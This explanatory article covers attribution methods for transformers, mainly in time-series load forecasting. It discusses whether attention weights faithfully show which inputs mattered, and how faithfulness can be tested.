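# Transformers with built-in interpretability and the faithfulness of their attributions over time

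## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to inputs over time?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the hourly readings of a meter, and produces a prediction from it. Transformers underlie today's large language models, and engineers and hospitals also use them on time series to forecast electricity demand or estimate a patient's risk. They are often accurate but nearly always hard to interpret, because they output a number without the reasons for it. Attribution is the attempt to work out how much each part of the input contributed to that number. Usually a separate method computes the attribution after training. A smaller group of models has built-in interpretability, meaning that the model's own computation produces the attribution. The main question about these models is whether their attributions match what they compute,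 and whether the match lasts as new data come in over time.

### A forecast as a grid of inputs

*Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a time series as a sequence of observations in chronological order, and forecasting as the prediction of future values from past ones. Data on outside factors such as weather and holidays often improve the forecast. In a typical case, *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the hourly load (the power that consumers draw) of a grid operator in south-west Germany, 24 hours ahead. The inputs are past load, temperature, solar irradiance and a flag set to 1 on Sundays and public holidays. One of the paper's two models, Chronos-2, is a transformer that its developers had already trained on a large mix of other series.

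The input to such a model is a grid, with a row for each variable and a column for each time step. Here is an invented corner of one:

| | 06:00 | 07:00 | 08:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load (GW) | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Temperature (°C) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Holiday flag | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real grid is far bigger. Chronos-2 accepts up to 8,192 past hours, which makes 32,768 cells for four variables, and it also receives the next day's weather and holiday flag. A full attribution would give every cell a score.

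### Inside a transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for translating text. In the simplest version for time series, the model turns each column of the grid into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a code for its position, since the next operation would otherwise ignore order. That operation is self-attention, which mixes information between time steps:

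1. The layer multiplies each step's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. Ahmed, Tripathi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers in Time-Series Analysis*, compare this to a web search. The query is what someone types in, the keys are the topics it could match, and the values are the pages themselves.
2. For a given step, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every step. A large result means a close match. It divides each result by √d, where d is the length of the key, because dot products grow with d and very large scores make training stall.
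3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These are the attention weights.
4. The step's new vector is the average of all the values under those weights.

With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole thing fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

A transformer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. After attention comes a feed-forward block, a small network that processes each step separately. Residual connections add each part's input back to its output, so the result still includes the step's earlier vector. Attention and the feed-forward block together make one layer, and the original model's encoder had six layers with eight heads each.

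This mixing makes attribution hard. By the second layer, the vector at 08:00 already contains information from 06:00 and 07:00, so a weight on "08:00" applies to a blend of hours. If the model has merged load and temperature into one vector per hour, a weight on the hour can't separate them. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) also points out that an element can receive high attention without mattering to the output. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret, but researchers still dispute how much the weights reveal.

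### Contributions in a model simple enough to read

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution of a prediction F(x) relative to a baseline input x′ as a list of numbers, one per input. Each number is that input's contribution, and it can be negative. The baseline represents absence, because measuring an input's contribution requires comparing the output with what it would have been without that input. The attribution satisfies completeness if the contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).

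In a linear model one can read the right answer off the formula. Take load (L) and temperature (T) from the grid above, and suppose a model predicts the load at 09:00 like this:

1.0 + 0.2·L₆ + 0.2·L₇ + 0.5·L₈ + 0·T₆ − 0.01·T₇ − 0.04·T₈

The prediction is 8.21 GW. Each input's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline value. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives the same rule with the average input as the baseline. The table uses two baselines, an average morning (8 GW and 10 °C at every hour) and all zeros.

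| Input | Weight | Value | Contribution against the average | Contribution against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load 06:00 | 0.2 | 7 | −0.20 | +1.40 |
| Load 07:00 | 0.2 | 8 | 0 | +1.60 |
| Load 08:00 | 0.5 | 9 | +0.50 | +4.50 |
| Temperature 06:00 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 07:00 | −0.01 | 5 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Temperature 08:00 | −0.04 | 6 | +0.16 | −0.24 |
| Output at the baseline | | | 7.70 | 1.00 |
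| Total | | | 8.21 | 8.21 |

Two inputs have zero attribution against the average morning, for different reasons. The model never uses the 06:00 temperature. It does use the 07:00 load, but that load happened to be exactly average. The attribution to temperature also changes sign between the columns, because the morning was colder than average, which raised the forecast, but warmer than freezing, which lowered it. Both columns are correct, but they use different baselines, so an attribution is incomplete unless its baseline is stated. Sarpong and Commey (2026) extend this point to every method of this type in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

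### Methods that work after training

A transformer isn't linear, so nobody can read the attribution off this way. Post hoc methods, of which there are several families, compute an attribution for a trained model without changing it.

Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that multiplies this rate by the input's value. The weakness of gradient methods is saturation. If the output rose from 0 to 1 as the input changed and then went flat, the gradient on the flat part is zero, so the input gets no credit for the rise.

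Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplying by the difference between the two. The result always satisfies completeness. The method is old but still competitive. *TIMING* (2025) found that it beat more recent methods for time series, though on metrics introduced in the same paper.

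Occlusion replaces a cell or a block of cells with a stand-in value and records the change in the output.

Shapley-based methods do this for every combination of inputs. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. With n inputs, the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every subset of the other inputs and f(S) is the output when the model receives only S. This takes 2ⁿ runs of the model, which is hopeless for 32,768 cells. Hertel and colleagues therefore merged the grid into seven groups (four stretches of past load and three other variables) and ran each model 128 times per explanation. That took about five seconds with Chronos-2.

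Gradient-weighted attention is specific to transformers. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, keep the positive part, average over heads and accumulate the result from layer to layer.

On the linear model, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all reproduce the table exactly, given the same baseline, but they can disagree on other functions. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and both baselines are zero. Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients attribute the whole output to the first input, while a Shapley value splits it evenly between the two. Both satisfy completeness, and it's hard to say that either is wrong. Methods also disagree beyond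 toy functions. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Faithful, plausible, built in

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against choosing between conflicting attributions by which one makes more sense, as most people do. They separate faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, but the highlights would not reflect how the model reached its answer.

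The same caution applies to the load forecasts. Hertel and colleagues report that their attributions show holidays lowering the forecast and a temperature drop on a cold day raising it, which fits what engineers know about demand. This is good evidence that the attributions are plausible, but not that they are faithful, since a model could be using the wrong inputs while its attribution showed the expected ones.

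Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will always misrepresent the model on some input, and finding one such input proves little. They would rather know how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, though this is difficult to measure.

One response is to build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that a post hoc explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the original unnecessary. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict rearrest. Journalists approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so the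 approximation could fit well even if COMPAS never used race. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect lives unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate.

I̶n̶ practice this argument hits some methods harder than others.

This criticism is strongest against a second model that imitates the first. Integrated gradients and occlusion query the original model directly, so they can't attribute a prediction to a variable that the model never receives, but they still reduce a complicated function to a list of scores.

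Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful variables. In a project on power-grid failures in New York City, the algorithms Rudin's team tried differed by at most 1%. Evidence from load forecasting fits this view less well. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, forecast a week of hourly load and found a typical error of 554 MW for linear regression, about twice the transformer's 263 MW.

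Built-in designs try to keep most of that accuracy while making the attribution part of the computation. For instance, the load forecaster in *Interpretable Kolmogorov-Arnold Network with Feature-Isolated Temporal Attention Mechanism for Electricity Load Forecasting* (2026) applies attention to each variable separately and combines the variables only in a final, readable layer. Whether such a design achieves both has to be tested. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that models called "inherently interpretable" should face the same tests as post hoc methods.

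### Faithful to the model, not to the world

Even a perfectly faithful attribution describes only the model. The linear forecaster above gives the 06:00 temperature no weight, perhaps because the later temperatures already carried the same information, but the cold at 06:00 may still have affected demand. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions can be read as statements about causes only under extra assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state.

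*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) isolates the problem in an example with two time steps, where the earlier value partly determines the later one. If a model uses only the later value, a faithful attribution must give the earlier value a score of zero, however strongly it affects the later one in the data. Integrated gradients do so. The paper then makes the later value an exact multiple of the earlier one and adds a term to the model that measures any deviation from this relationship. On real data the term is always zero, so the predictions don't change, but integrated gradients now give the earlier value a score of 0.20.

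The paper counts this as a failure because the two models never differ on data that can occur. One could reply that the new formula contains the earlier value, and that this value would affect its output if the pattern ever broke. Which view is right depends on whether faithfulness covers inputs the model will never receive. The same question arises whenever a method deletes or alters inputs.

### Three meanings of "over time"

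People who ask for attributions over time may want to know which past step mattered for a forecast. For Chronos-2, Hertel and colleagues found that past load received 89% of the total attribution across the test year. The most recent day received 22%, nearly as much as everything more than four weeks old (24%).

They may instead want to know how a variable's importance changes from one step to the next. The holiday flag received only 4.5% over the year. On 6 January, a public holiday in that region, it pulled the forecast down. On 7 January it pushed the forecast up, but the previous day's low load pulled it down, and the model predicted too little. A yearly average hides the fact that the flag matters a lot on a few days and hardly at all on the rest.

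They may also want to know whether the attribution stays faithful as the history grows or new data arrive. A hospital model might run every hour on a growing record, and an attribution that matched the model's computation after six hours may not match it after sixty. Researchers have studied this much less. *NVExplain* (2026) comes close, as it scores each pair of past step and forecast step and checks how stable the model's internal representation remains as the series evolves. It rightly treats stability and faithfulness as separate properties, because an attribution can stay the same and be wrong throughout, and a faithful attribution has to change when the model starts to rely on different inputs.

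## Do attention weights show which inputs mattered?

In an ordinary transformer, attention weights often don't show which inputs mattered, though in some simple models they track importance fairly well. They are the obvious candidate for a built-in attribution because the model already computes one for each past time step, and they add up to 1, so they look like shares of importance. Most of the reasons they can mislead in an ordinary transformer follow from the arithmetic of the attention layer.

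### Where weight and importance come apart

An attention layer multiplies each weight by a value vector, and only the product reaches the output. Suppose a forecasting model with one attention layer assigns weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two past hours. With a weight of 1, the first hour's value would add 0.1 GW to the forecast and the second hour's would add 5 GW. With their actual weights, they add 0.09 GW and 0.5 GW, so the hour with the smaller weight contributes more to the forecast.

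| | Weight | Worth of the value (GW) | Contribution (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Hour B | 0.1 | 5 | 0.50 |

Hour A has nine times the weight and less than a fifth of the contribution.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) observed this in a real model. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, they ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, a widely used language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. BERT's input has a separator marker after each paragraph, and earlier researchers had noticed that these markers receive very large weights. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the markers' value vectors were short, and tended to be shorter where the weight was larger (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the markers contributed little. Common words also tended to have shorter value vectors than rare words (a correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length), while rarity had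 almost no relation to the weight (0.06). BERT had learned to reduce the contribution of common words through their value vectors, which a picture of the weights can't show.

A model can put large attention weights on inputs it barely uses, because softmax forces the weights to sum to 1 even when no position is relevant. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes how the excess weight collects on a few positions, often the first one, called attention sinks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a language model in which the first token (a word or piece of a word) received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that the value vector at a sink is usually close to zero, so the large weight adds almost nothing to the output.

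A small experiment suggests that attention sinks arise because softmax weights must sum to 1. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) trained single-layer models on a task built around a trigger token. At every position without the trigger, softmax attention put nearly all its weight on the first position. Replacing softmax with a function whose outputs needn't sum to 1 removed the sink and gave similar accuracy. In a time series, the first position is the oldest step in the look-back window. If a forecaster had a sink there, anyone reading its weights would conclude that the oldest step mattered most.

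Attention weights also aren't comparable across heads, because each head has its own value matrix, but people often average them anyway. If one head gives yesterday 0.9 and last week 0.1, and another does the reverse, the average is 0.5 each, even if the second head has fifty times the effect on the output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which researchers removed heads one by one. Heads that put high weights on neighbouring words were among the least important, while some heads with lower weights were essential for rare words.

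Inputs also blend together more with each layer. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to estimate how much of each vector in BERT came from the word at its own position. The median was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. That word was still the largest single contributor in most cases, but in the last two layers another word contributed more 30% of the time. Time-series transformers may blend inputs less, since they are often shallower. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2023), in *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series*, cite evidence that three to six layers work best for these models, but warn that nobody knows how best to read or combine their many attention matrices.

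Finally, a step can keep most of its own information through the residual connections even when its attention weight on itself is near zero. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) included these connections and the rescaling that follows them in their analysis. They found that mixing between words through attention changed the vectors less than researchers had assumed.

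### The dispute of 2019

The best-known argument about whether attention explains a model's predictions concerned an older kind of model, in which a recurrent network (the encoder) read the text word by word and produced a vector for each word. A single attention layer then averaged these vectors and passed the result to a classifier.

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

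The agreement test compared attention weights with gradients and with the change in output after leaving out each word, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. With a recurrent encoder, the average correlation across the datasets ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 for gradients and from −0.01 to 0.47 for leave-one-out scores. With an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.50 and 0.79. Both models used the same kind of attention layer, but in the recurrent model each weighted vector also contained information from other words.

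For the second test, they kept the trained model fixed and changed only its attention weights. First they shuffled the weights 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. Then they searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They often found alternatives close to the maximum possible distance from the original weights. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", and an alternative set highlighted "was". The model gave the review a score of 0.01 either way, and shuffling changed that score by a median of only 0.006.

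One exception, which matters for medical uses, was the task of detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries averaging 1,858 words. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words are near-certain signs of the diagnosis, so shifting weight away from them deprives the model of the evidence it needs.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) intervened more directly by setting chosen weights to zero, rescaling the rest to sum to 1 and checking whether the predicted class changed. In one family of models, which used attention to average sentences, they erased the highest weight and, separately, a random one. Neither erasure changed the predicted class for 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset. Redundancy may be part of the reason, since a question about sport can mention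 sport in several sentences.

So they also erased attention weights in order, from the top of a ranking down, until the model's predicted class changed. A good ranking should change the class after few erasures. Ranking by attention usually beat a random order but often lost to ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's result and suggests that attention ranked poorly largely because the encoder had spread the evidence from a few words over many vectors.

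Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and altered them separately for each text, so a trained model might not have been able to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be good without being the only one.

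In "Attention is not not Explanation" (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. On two news datasets, a model with equal weights on every word scored almost as well as one with learned weights (0.960 against 0.964, and 0.934 against 0.942, where 1 is perfect). They dropped both datasets, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

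They then trained complete adversarial models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. On all four remaining datasets, they found models with clearly different attention and about the same accuracy, though the weights could vary less across a whole dataset than Jain and Wallace's search implied. Finally, they gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word separately, and measured how well it could classify with them.

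| Dataset | Original model, learned weights | Original model, equal weights | Simple network, original's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

Except on anaemia, the original weights were much more useful than the adversarial ones. This is good evidence that training puts information about the task into the weights, but weaker evidence that the weights are faithful. A weight can mark a word that is useful to some other network while the model it came from relies on something else. The adversarial models don't settle whether attention is faithful either, because each computed its predictions with its own odd weights. Of these experiments, Serrano and Smith's erasures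 come closest to testing faithfulness, since they change what a given model uses and show what happens. But they too apply only to the vectors entering the attention layer, not to the original words.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace conceded that gradients aren't a ground truth and that a real attention layer might never produce their adversarial weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that alternative weights exist, and that this is a problem for anyone who wants a single faithful explanation of a model.

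Later work explains some of the odd results. If an encoder produces nearly the same vector for every word, any weights give nearly the same average, so shuffling them has little effect. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) trained recurrent networks to keep these vectors distinct. Shuffling the weights then changed the output considerably, and erasing fewer of the top weights was enough to flip a decision. The 2019 results were therefore partly specific to one kind of encoder. Transformers have the same weakness in a stronger form, because every layer after the first works on vectors that already combine information from different words.

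### When the output doesn't determine the weights

Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights and found them. Brunner and colleagues proved that such alternatives must exist in transformers once the sequence is long enough.

If the values for three hours are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an average of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The weights therefore can't be recovered from the average alone. More generally, when a head averages n value vectors of length d, a given output imposes d equations on the n weights, and the requirement that they sum to 1 adds one more. If n is larger than d + 1, the weights can move in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without changing the output. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough move keeps them positive and gives another valid set of weights.

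BERT's attention heads have dimension d = 64, and its inputs can be 512 tokens long. In a forecaster with heads of the same size and a week of hourly data as input (n = 168), the attention weights in every head could vary in at least 103 independent directions without changing the head's output.

Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no influence on the head's output. For texts shorter than 64 tokens it equals ordinary attention, and the two differ more as texts get longer. In BERT's middle layers, the large peak on the separator marker disappeared under effective attention, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring value vectors. However, effective weights can be negative, so they can't be read as proportions. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a variant that keeps them positive and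 summing to 1.

The proof assumes that the model can produce any set of attention weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that a real model must compute its weights from queries and keys, which limits the possible sets, and that the size of the key vector therefore affects how far the output determines the weights.

The proof shows that the prediction alone can't confirm the weights, but it doesn't show that they're meaningless. The model did use one particular set of weights, and the choice can matter for other inputs. In the example above, suppose the third hour is missing and the model rescales the other two weights. The first set now gives 1.75 and the second gives 1.33, even though both fit the original prediction.

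### Why one score per input may not be enough

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, a transformer's output can't be a sum of separate scores for each input. Under those assumptions, even if someone solved all these problems and found the right score for each input, removing an input with a score of 0.5 wouldn't always lower the output by 0.5, though people would naturally read the scores that way.

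An additive model gives each token tᵢ a weight, which may depend on its position i, and adds the weights up:

F(t₁, …, tₙ) = b + Σᵢ wᵢ(tᵢ)

The proof that a one-layer transformer can't equal such a model is short:

1. Take a token with a non-zero weight and feed the transformer one copy of it, then two copies, then three.
2. All the copies have the same value vector. The attention weights sum to 1, so the average is that same vector, however many copies there are.
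3. The rest of the model receives only this average and the residual vector at the position where it reads off its answer. Neither has changed, so the output stays the same.
4. In an additive model, the output has to change each time a copy with a non-zero weight arrives. The two models therefore can't be equal.

Adding layers doesn't help, because every position has the same vector after the first layer, and the same argument applies to each later layer. The only exceptions are trivial models whose output is constant or depends only on the first token.

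The proof assumes that the transformer has no position codes, but real ones nearly always do. With them, a model could in principle count the copies of a repeated word. Leemann and colleagues argue that its feed-forward block would then have to undo the softmax division for every possible sequence, which is too much for a network of reasonable size. This is only a plausibility argument, so they also tested it. They generated texts of about 15 words from a vocabulary of ten, each word with a fixed weight, and trained BERT, a smaller version of it and GPT-2, all with position codes. They then fed in the word "perfect" repeatedly, which should raise the output by 1.5 with each copy. A plain fully connected network followed the rise well, but the transformers' output stayed almost flat, regardless of the number of layers.

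The proof also requires sequences of varying length, but many forecasters use inputs of fixed length. If a model always receives exactly three hours, one head can learn fixed weights of 2/9, 2/9 and 5/9, and a later step can multiply the average by 0.9. This gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 times the three loads, which is the load part of the linear forecaster in the previous section. So for a fixed look-back window, the proof doesn't support Leemann and colleagues' suggestion that their result may help explain why transformers have done poorly in some forecasting comparisons. The proof is more relevant to patient records, which grow with every measurement. A transformer without position or time codes would give the same output for one high reading as for five identical ones.

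Their alternative is the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM, which gives every token two scores. The value v is the token's effect on its own, and the importance s decides how much that value counts in company:

F(t) = Σᵢ αᵢ v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

F is the log odds of one class over the other. Adding a constant to every s doesn't change F, so SLALOM fixes the sum of the s values. If "great" has v = 2 and exp(s) = 3, and "the" has v = 1 and exp(s) = 1, then F is 2 for "great" alone, 1 for "the" alone, and (3·2 + 1·1)/4 = 1.75 for both together. An additive model would give 3 for the pair. Leemann and colleagues saw this pattern in a real film review, in which "the" had a positive value but so little importance that other words easily outweighed it.

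The same example shows a problem with single scores. Three copies of "great" give an output of 2. If an empty text gives 0, Shapley values credit each copy with 2/3, and the credits add up to the output, as completeness requires. But removing one copy leaves the output at 2, not 1.33, so the scores fail agreement. No other way of dividing the 2 among the copies would fix that.

SLALOM is a post hoc method that fits the two scores to the transformer's outputs, either on random pairs of words (the fast version) or on copies of the text with words removed (the accurate version). Leemann and colleagues tested it by removing up to ten words from a text and comparing the predicted change in output with the actual change. The accurate version's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the layers and divides it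 among the inputs. SLALOM had some advantage because it had trained on similar removals, but LIME, which fits a linear model to altered inputs, had too and did worse, so the form of SLALOM's model seems to matter. When the test used just the ranking of the words, SLALOM only matched Shapley values. SLALOM took two to four seconds per explanation, compared with almost twelve for Shapley values and 0.02 for relevance propagation.

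Leemann and colleagues don't recommend SLALOM for models without attention-like behaviour. Because SLALOM scores tokens individually, it also misses effects that depend on a whole phrase. In load forecasting, it might similarly miss the effect of a cold spell that matters only because it lasted three days.

### Repairs that keep the architecture

Other researchers have tried to correct the weights without changing the transformer. (Changing the attention layer itself is a different approach, with its own section below.)

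**Attention rollout** deals with depth and residual connections. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the weights over heads in each layer to get a matrix W, and mix it with the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection:

A = 0.5·W + 0.5·I

They then multiply the matrices of all layers together. Each entry of the product sums the contributions of all paths from an input to a final position, where a path's contribution is the product of the weights along it.

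They tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded the drop in the probability of the right answer. The final layer's raw weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these drops, against 0.71 for rollout. The improvement was much smaller on a small version of BERT trained to judge film reviews, where the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

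Rollout ignores the value vectors, so a sink with a huge weight and a near-zero value vector still gets full credit. It also ignores the feed-forward blocks, treats all heads as equal and assumes that the residual connection carries exactly half of the signal. Because it takes no account of the output, it gives the same map whichever class the model predicts, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. In a forecast, it couldn't distinguish an hour that raised the prediction from one that lowered it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) rightly treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the model's internal vectors change.

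Rollout has a further problem in models that can only attend backwards in time, as many language models and some forecasters do. Credit can only move backwards, so it collects at the start. Suppose that in every layer the second of two hours gives 0.6 of its attention to the first hour and 0.4 to itself. Mixing with the identity matrix changes these weights to 0.3 and 0.7. Rollout then credits the first hour with 0.30 after one layer, 0.51 after two and 0.88 after six, although the weights are the same in every layer. Abnar and Zuidema warn about this bias and say that such models need a correction before rollout is applied.

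They also propose attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from each input to the output. It did about as well as rollout on the verb task, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the sequence length. *AtMan* (2023) rules it out for large language models for that reason.

**Norm-based attention**, which Kobayashi and colleagues used to examine BERT, replaces the weight α with the length of the weighted value vector, ‖α f(x)‖, where f(x) is the value after the head's output matrix. This deals with sinks and unequal heads. In a German-to-English translation model, it also matched words with their translations more accurately than the raw weights did. But length leaves out direction, so two hours with long value vectors pointing opposite ways both get high scores even though they cancel out. A long vector may also point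 in a direction that the later layers don't use. And because a length is never negative, these scores can't show that an input pushed the forecast down. The 2021 version adds the residual connection and the rescaling step, but it still measures what happens inside a layer, not the effect on the final prediction.

**Gradient weighting** accounts for the prediction by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, as Serrano and Smith did in their best ranking. In the example at the start of this section, the gradients equal the worth of the two values, 0.1 and 5, so the products are 0.09 and 0.50, which are exactly the right contributions. *GMAR* (2025) instead uses gradients to weight each head in rollout.

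The products are exact only when the output is a linear function of the weights. In a deep network, gradient weighting suffers from saturation, like other gradient methods. It also treats the weights as independent, although softmax can't raise one without lowering others. Chefer and colleagues' multi-layer version keeps only the positive products, which makes sense for finding what supports a class in an image. In a load forecast, it would discard much of the evidence about a holiday, which mainly lowers demand.

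## How can one test whether an attribution is faithful?

No single test settles whether an attribution is faithful. On real data, nobody knows which inputs a model relied on, and *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that if we did know, we wouldn't need an attribution. Researchers therefore either build data for which they know the answer, or change the inputs, the training or the model's weights and check whether the results are consistent with a faithful attribution. Most tests remove inputs, and most of the difficulties arise because a model may treat a damaged input quite differently from an intact one.

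### Planting the answer in the data

The most direct test uses synthetic data. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, generated 150-step series of random noise and added a pattern (a level shift, a pulse, a wave or a trend) in a window of 30 or 60 steps at a random position. The two classes differed only in the pattern's height or length. A classifier therefore had to use the window, and a good attribution should give the steps inside it the highest scores.

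To measure this, one goes down the ranking from the highest score. At each point, precision is the share of the steps so far that lie in the window, and recall is the share of the window found so far. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the window's share of the series, which is 0.2 for 30 steps and 0.4 for 60. Baer and colleagues correct for this:

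corrected AUPRC = (AUPRC − share) / (1 − share)

An AUPRC of 0.6 becomes 0.50 for the short window and 0.33 for the long one.

The test measures whether an attribution finds what the designer planted, which is the same as faithfulness only if the model used all of it. When the classes differed in the length of a level shift, both networks in the study classified every test series correctly, yet integrated gradients got a corrected score of −0.10 on the longer shift, worse than random. Baer and colleagues suggest that attention to the edges of the shift, where the level jumps, may explain the low score. If the networks used only the edges, a faithful attribution would highlight only the edges and score badly, and one that covered the whole shift would score well despite being wrong.

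### Deleting inputs in order

A deletion test needs no planted answer, so it works on any trained model and on real data:

1. Rank the time steps by their attribution.
2. Replace the top few with a stand-in value and record the output.
3. Replace the next few, and continue until a set share of the series is gone.

A deletion test removes the top-ranked time steps from the series first. If the ranking is good, the output should change quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank series and restores the top-ranked steps first, which should quickly bring back the original output.

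Since almost any damage changes the output, a steep curve means little without a comparison. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) compares the attribution's order with a random order. On 30 series drawn at random from 174,685, its attributions beat the random order in both deletion and insertion. Another option is to delete the lowest-ranked steps first and compare the two curves. The degradation score does this:

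DS = (1/m) Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ)

m is the number of rounds, Mᵢ is the predicted probability after round i when the most relevant steps go first, and Lᵢ is the probability when the least relevant go first. If the M values are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 and the L values are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.37. A score of zero means the order makes no difference.

These curves depend only on the order of the scores. Scores of 10, 9 and 1 give the same curve as scores of 3, 2 and 1, although they assign very different relative importance to the steps.

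Tests that delete several inputs at once can also mislead when contributions have opposite signs. Suppose one step raises a forecast by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3. Deleting both at once leaves the forecast unchanged, so an attribution that correctly ranked them at the top looks useless. *TIMING* shows that such tests favour methods that put inputs with the same sign together, even if those inputs matter less. Its alternative, the cumulative prediction difference, deletes inputs one at a time and adds up the size of each change, which gives 0.6 in this example.

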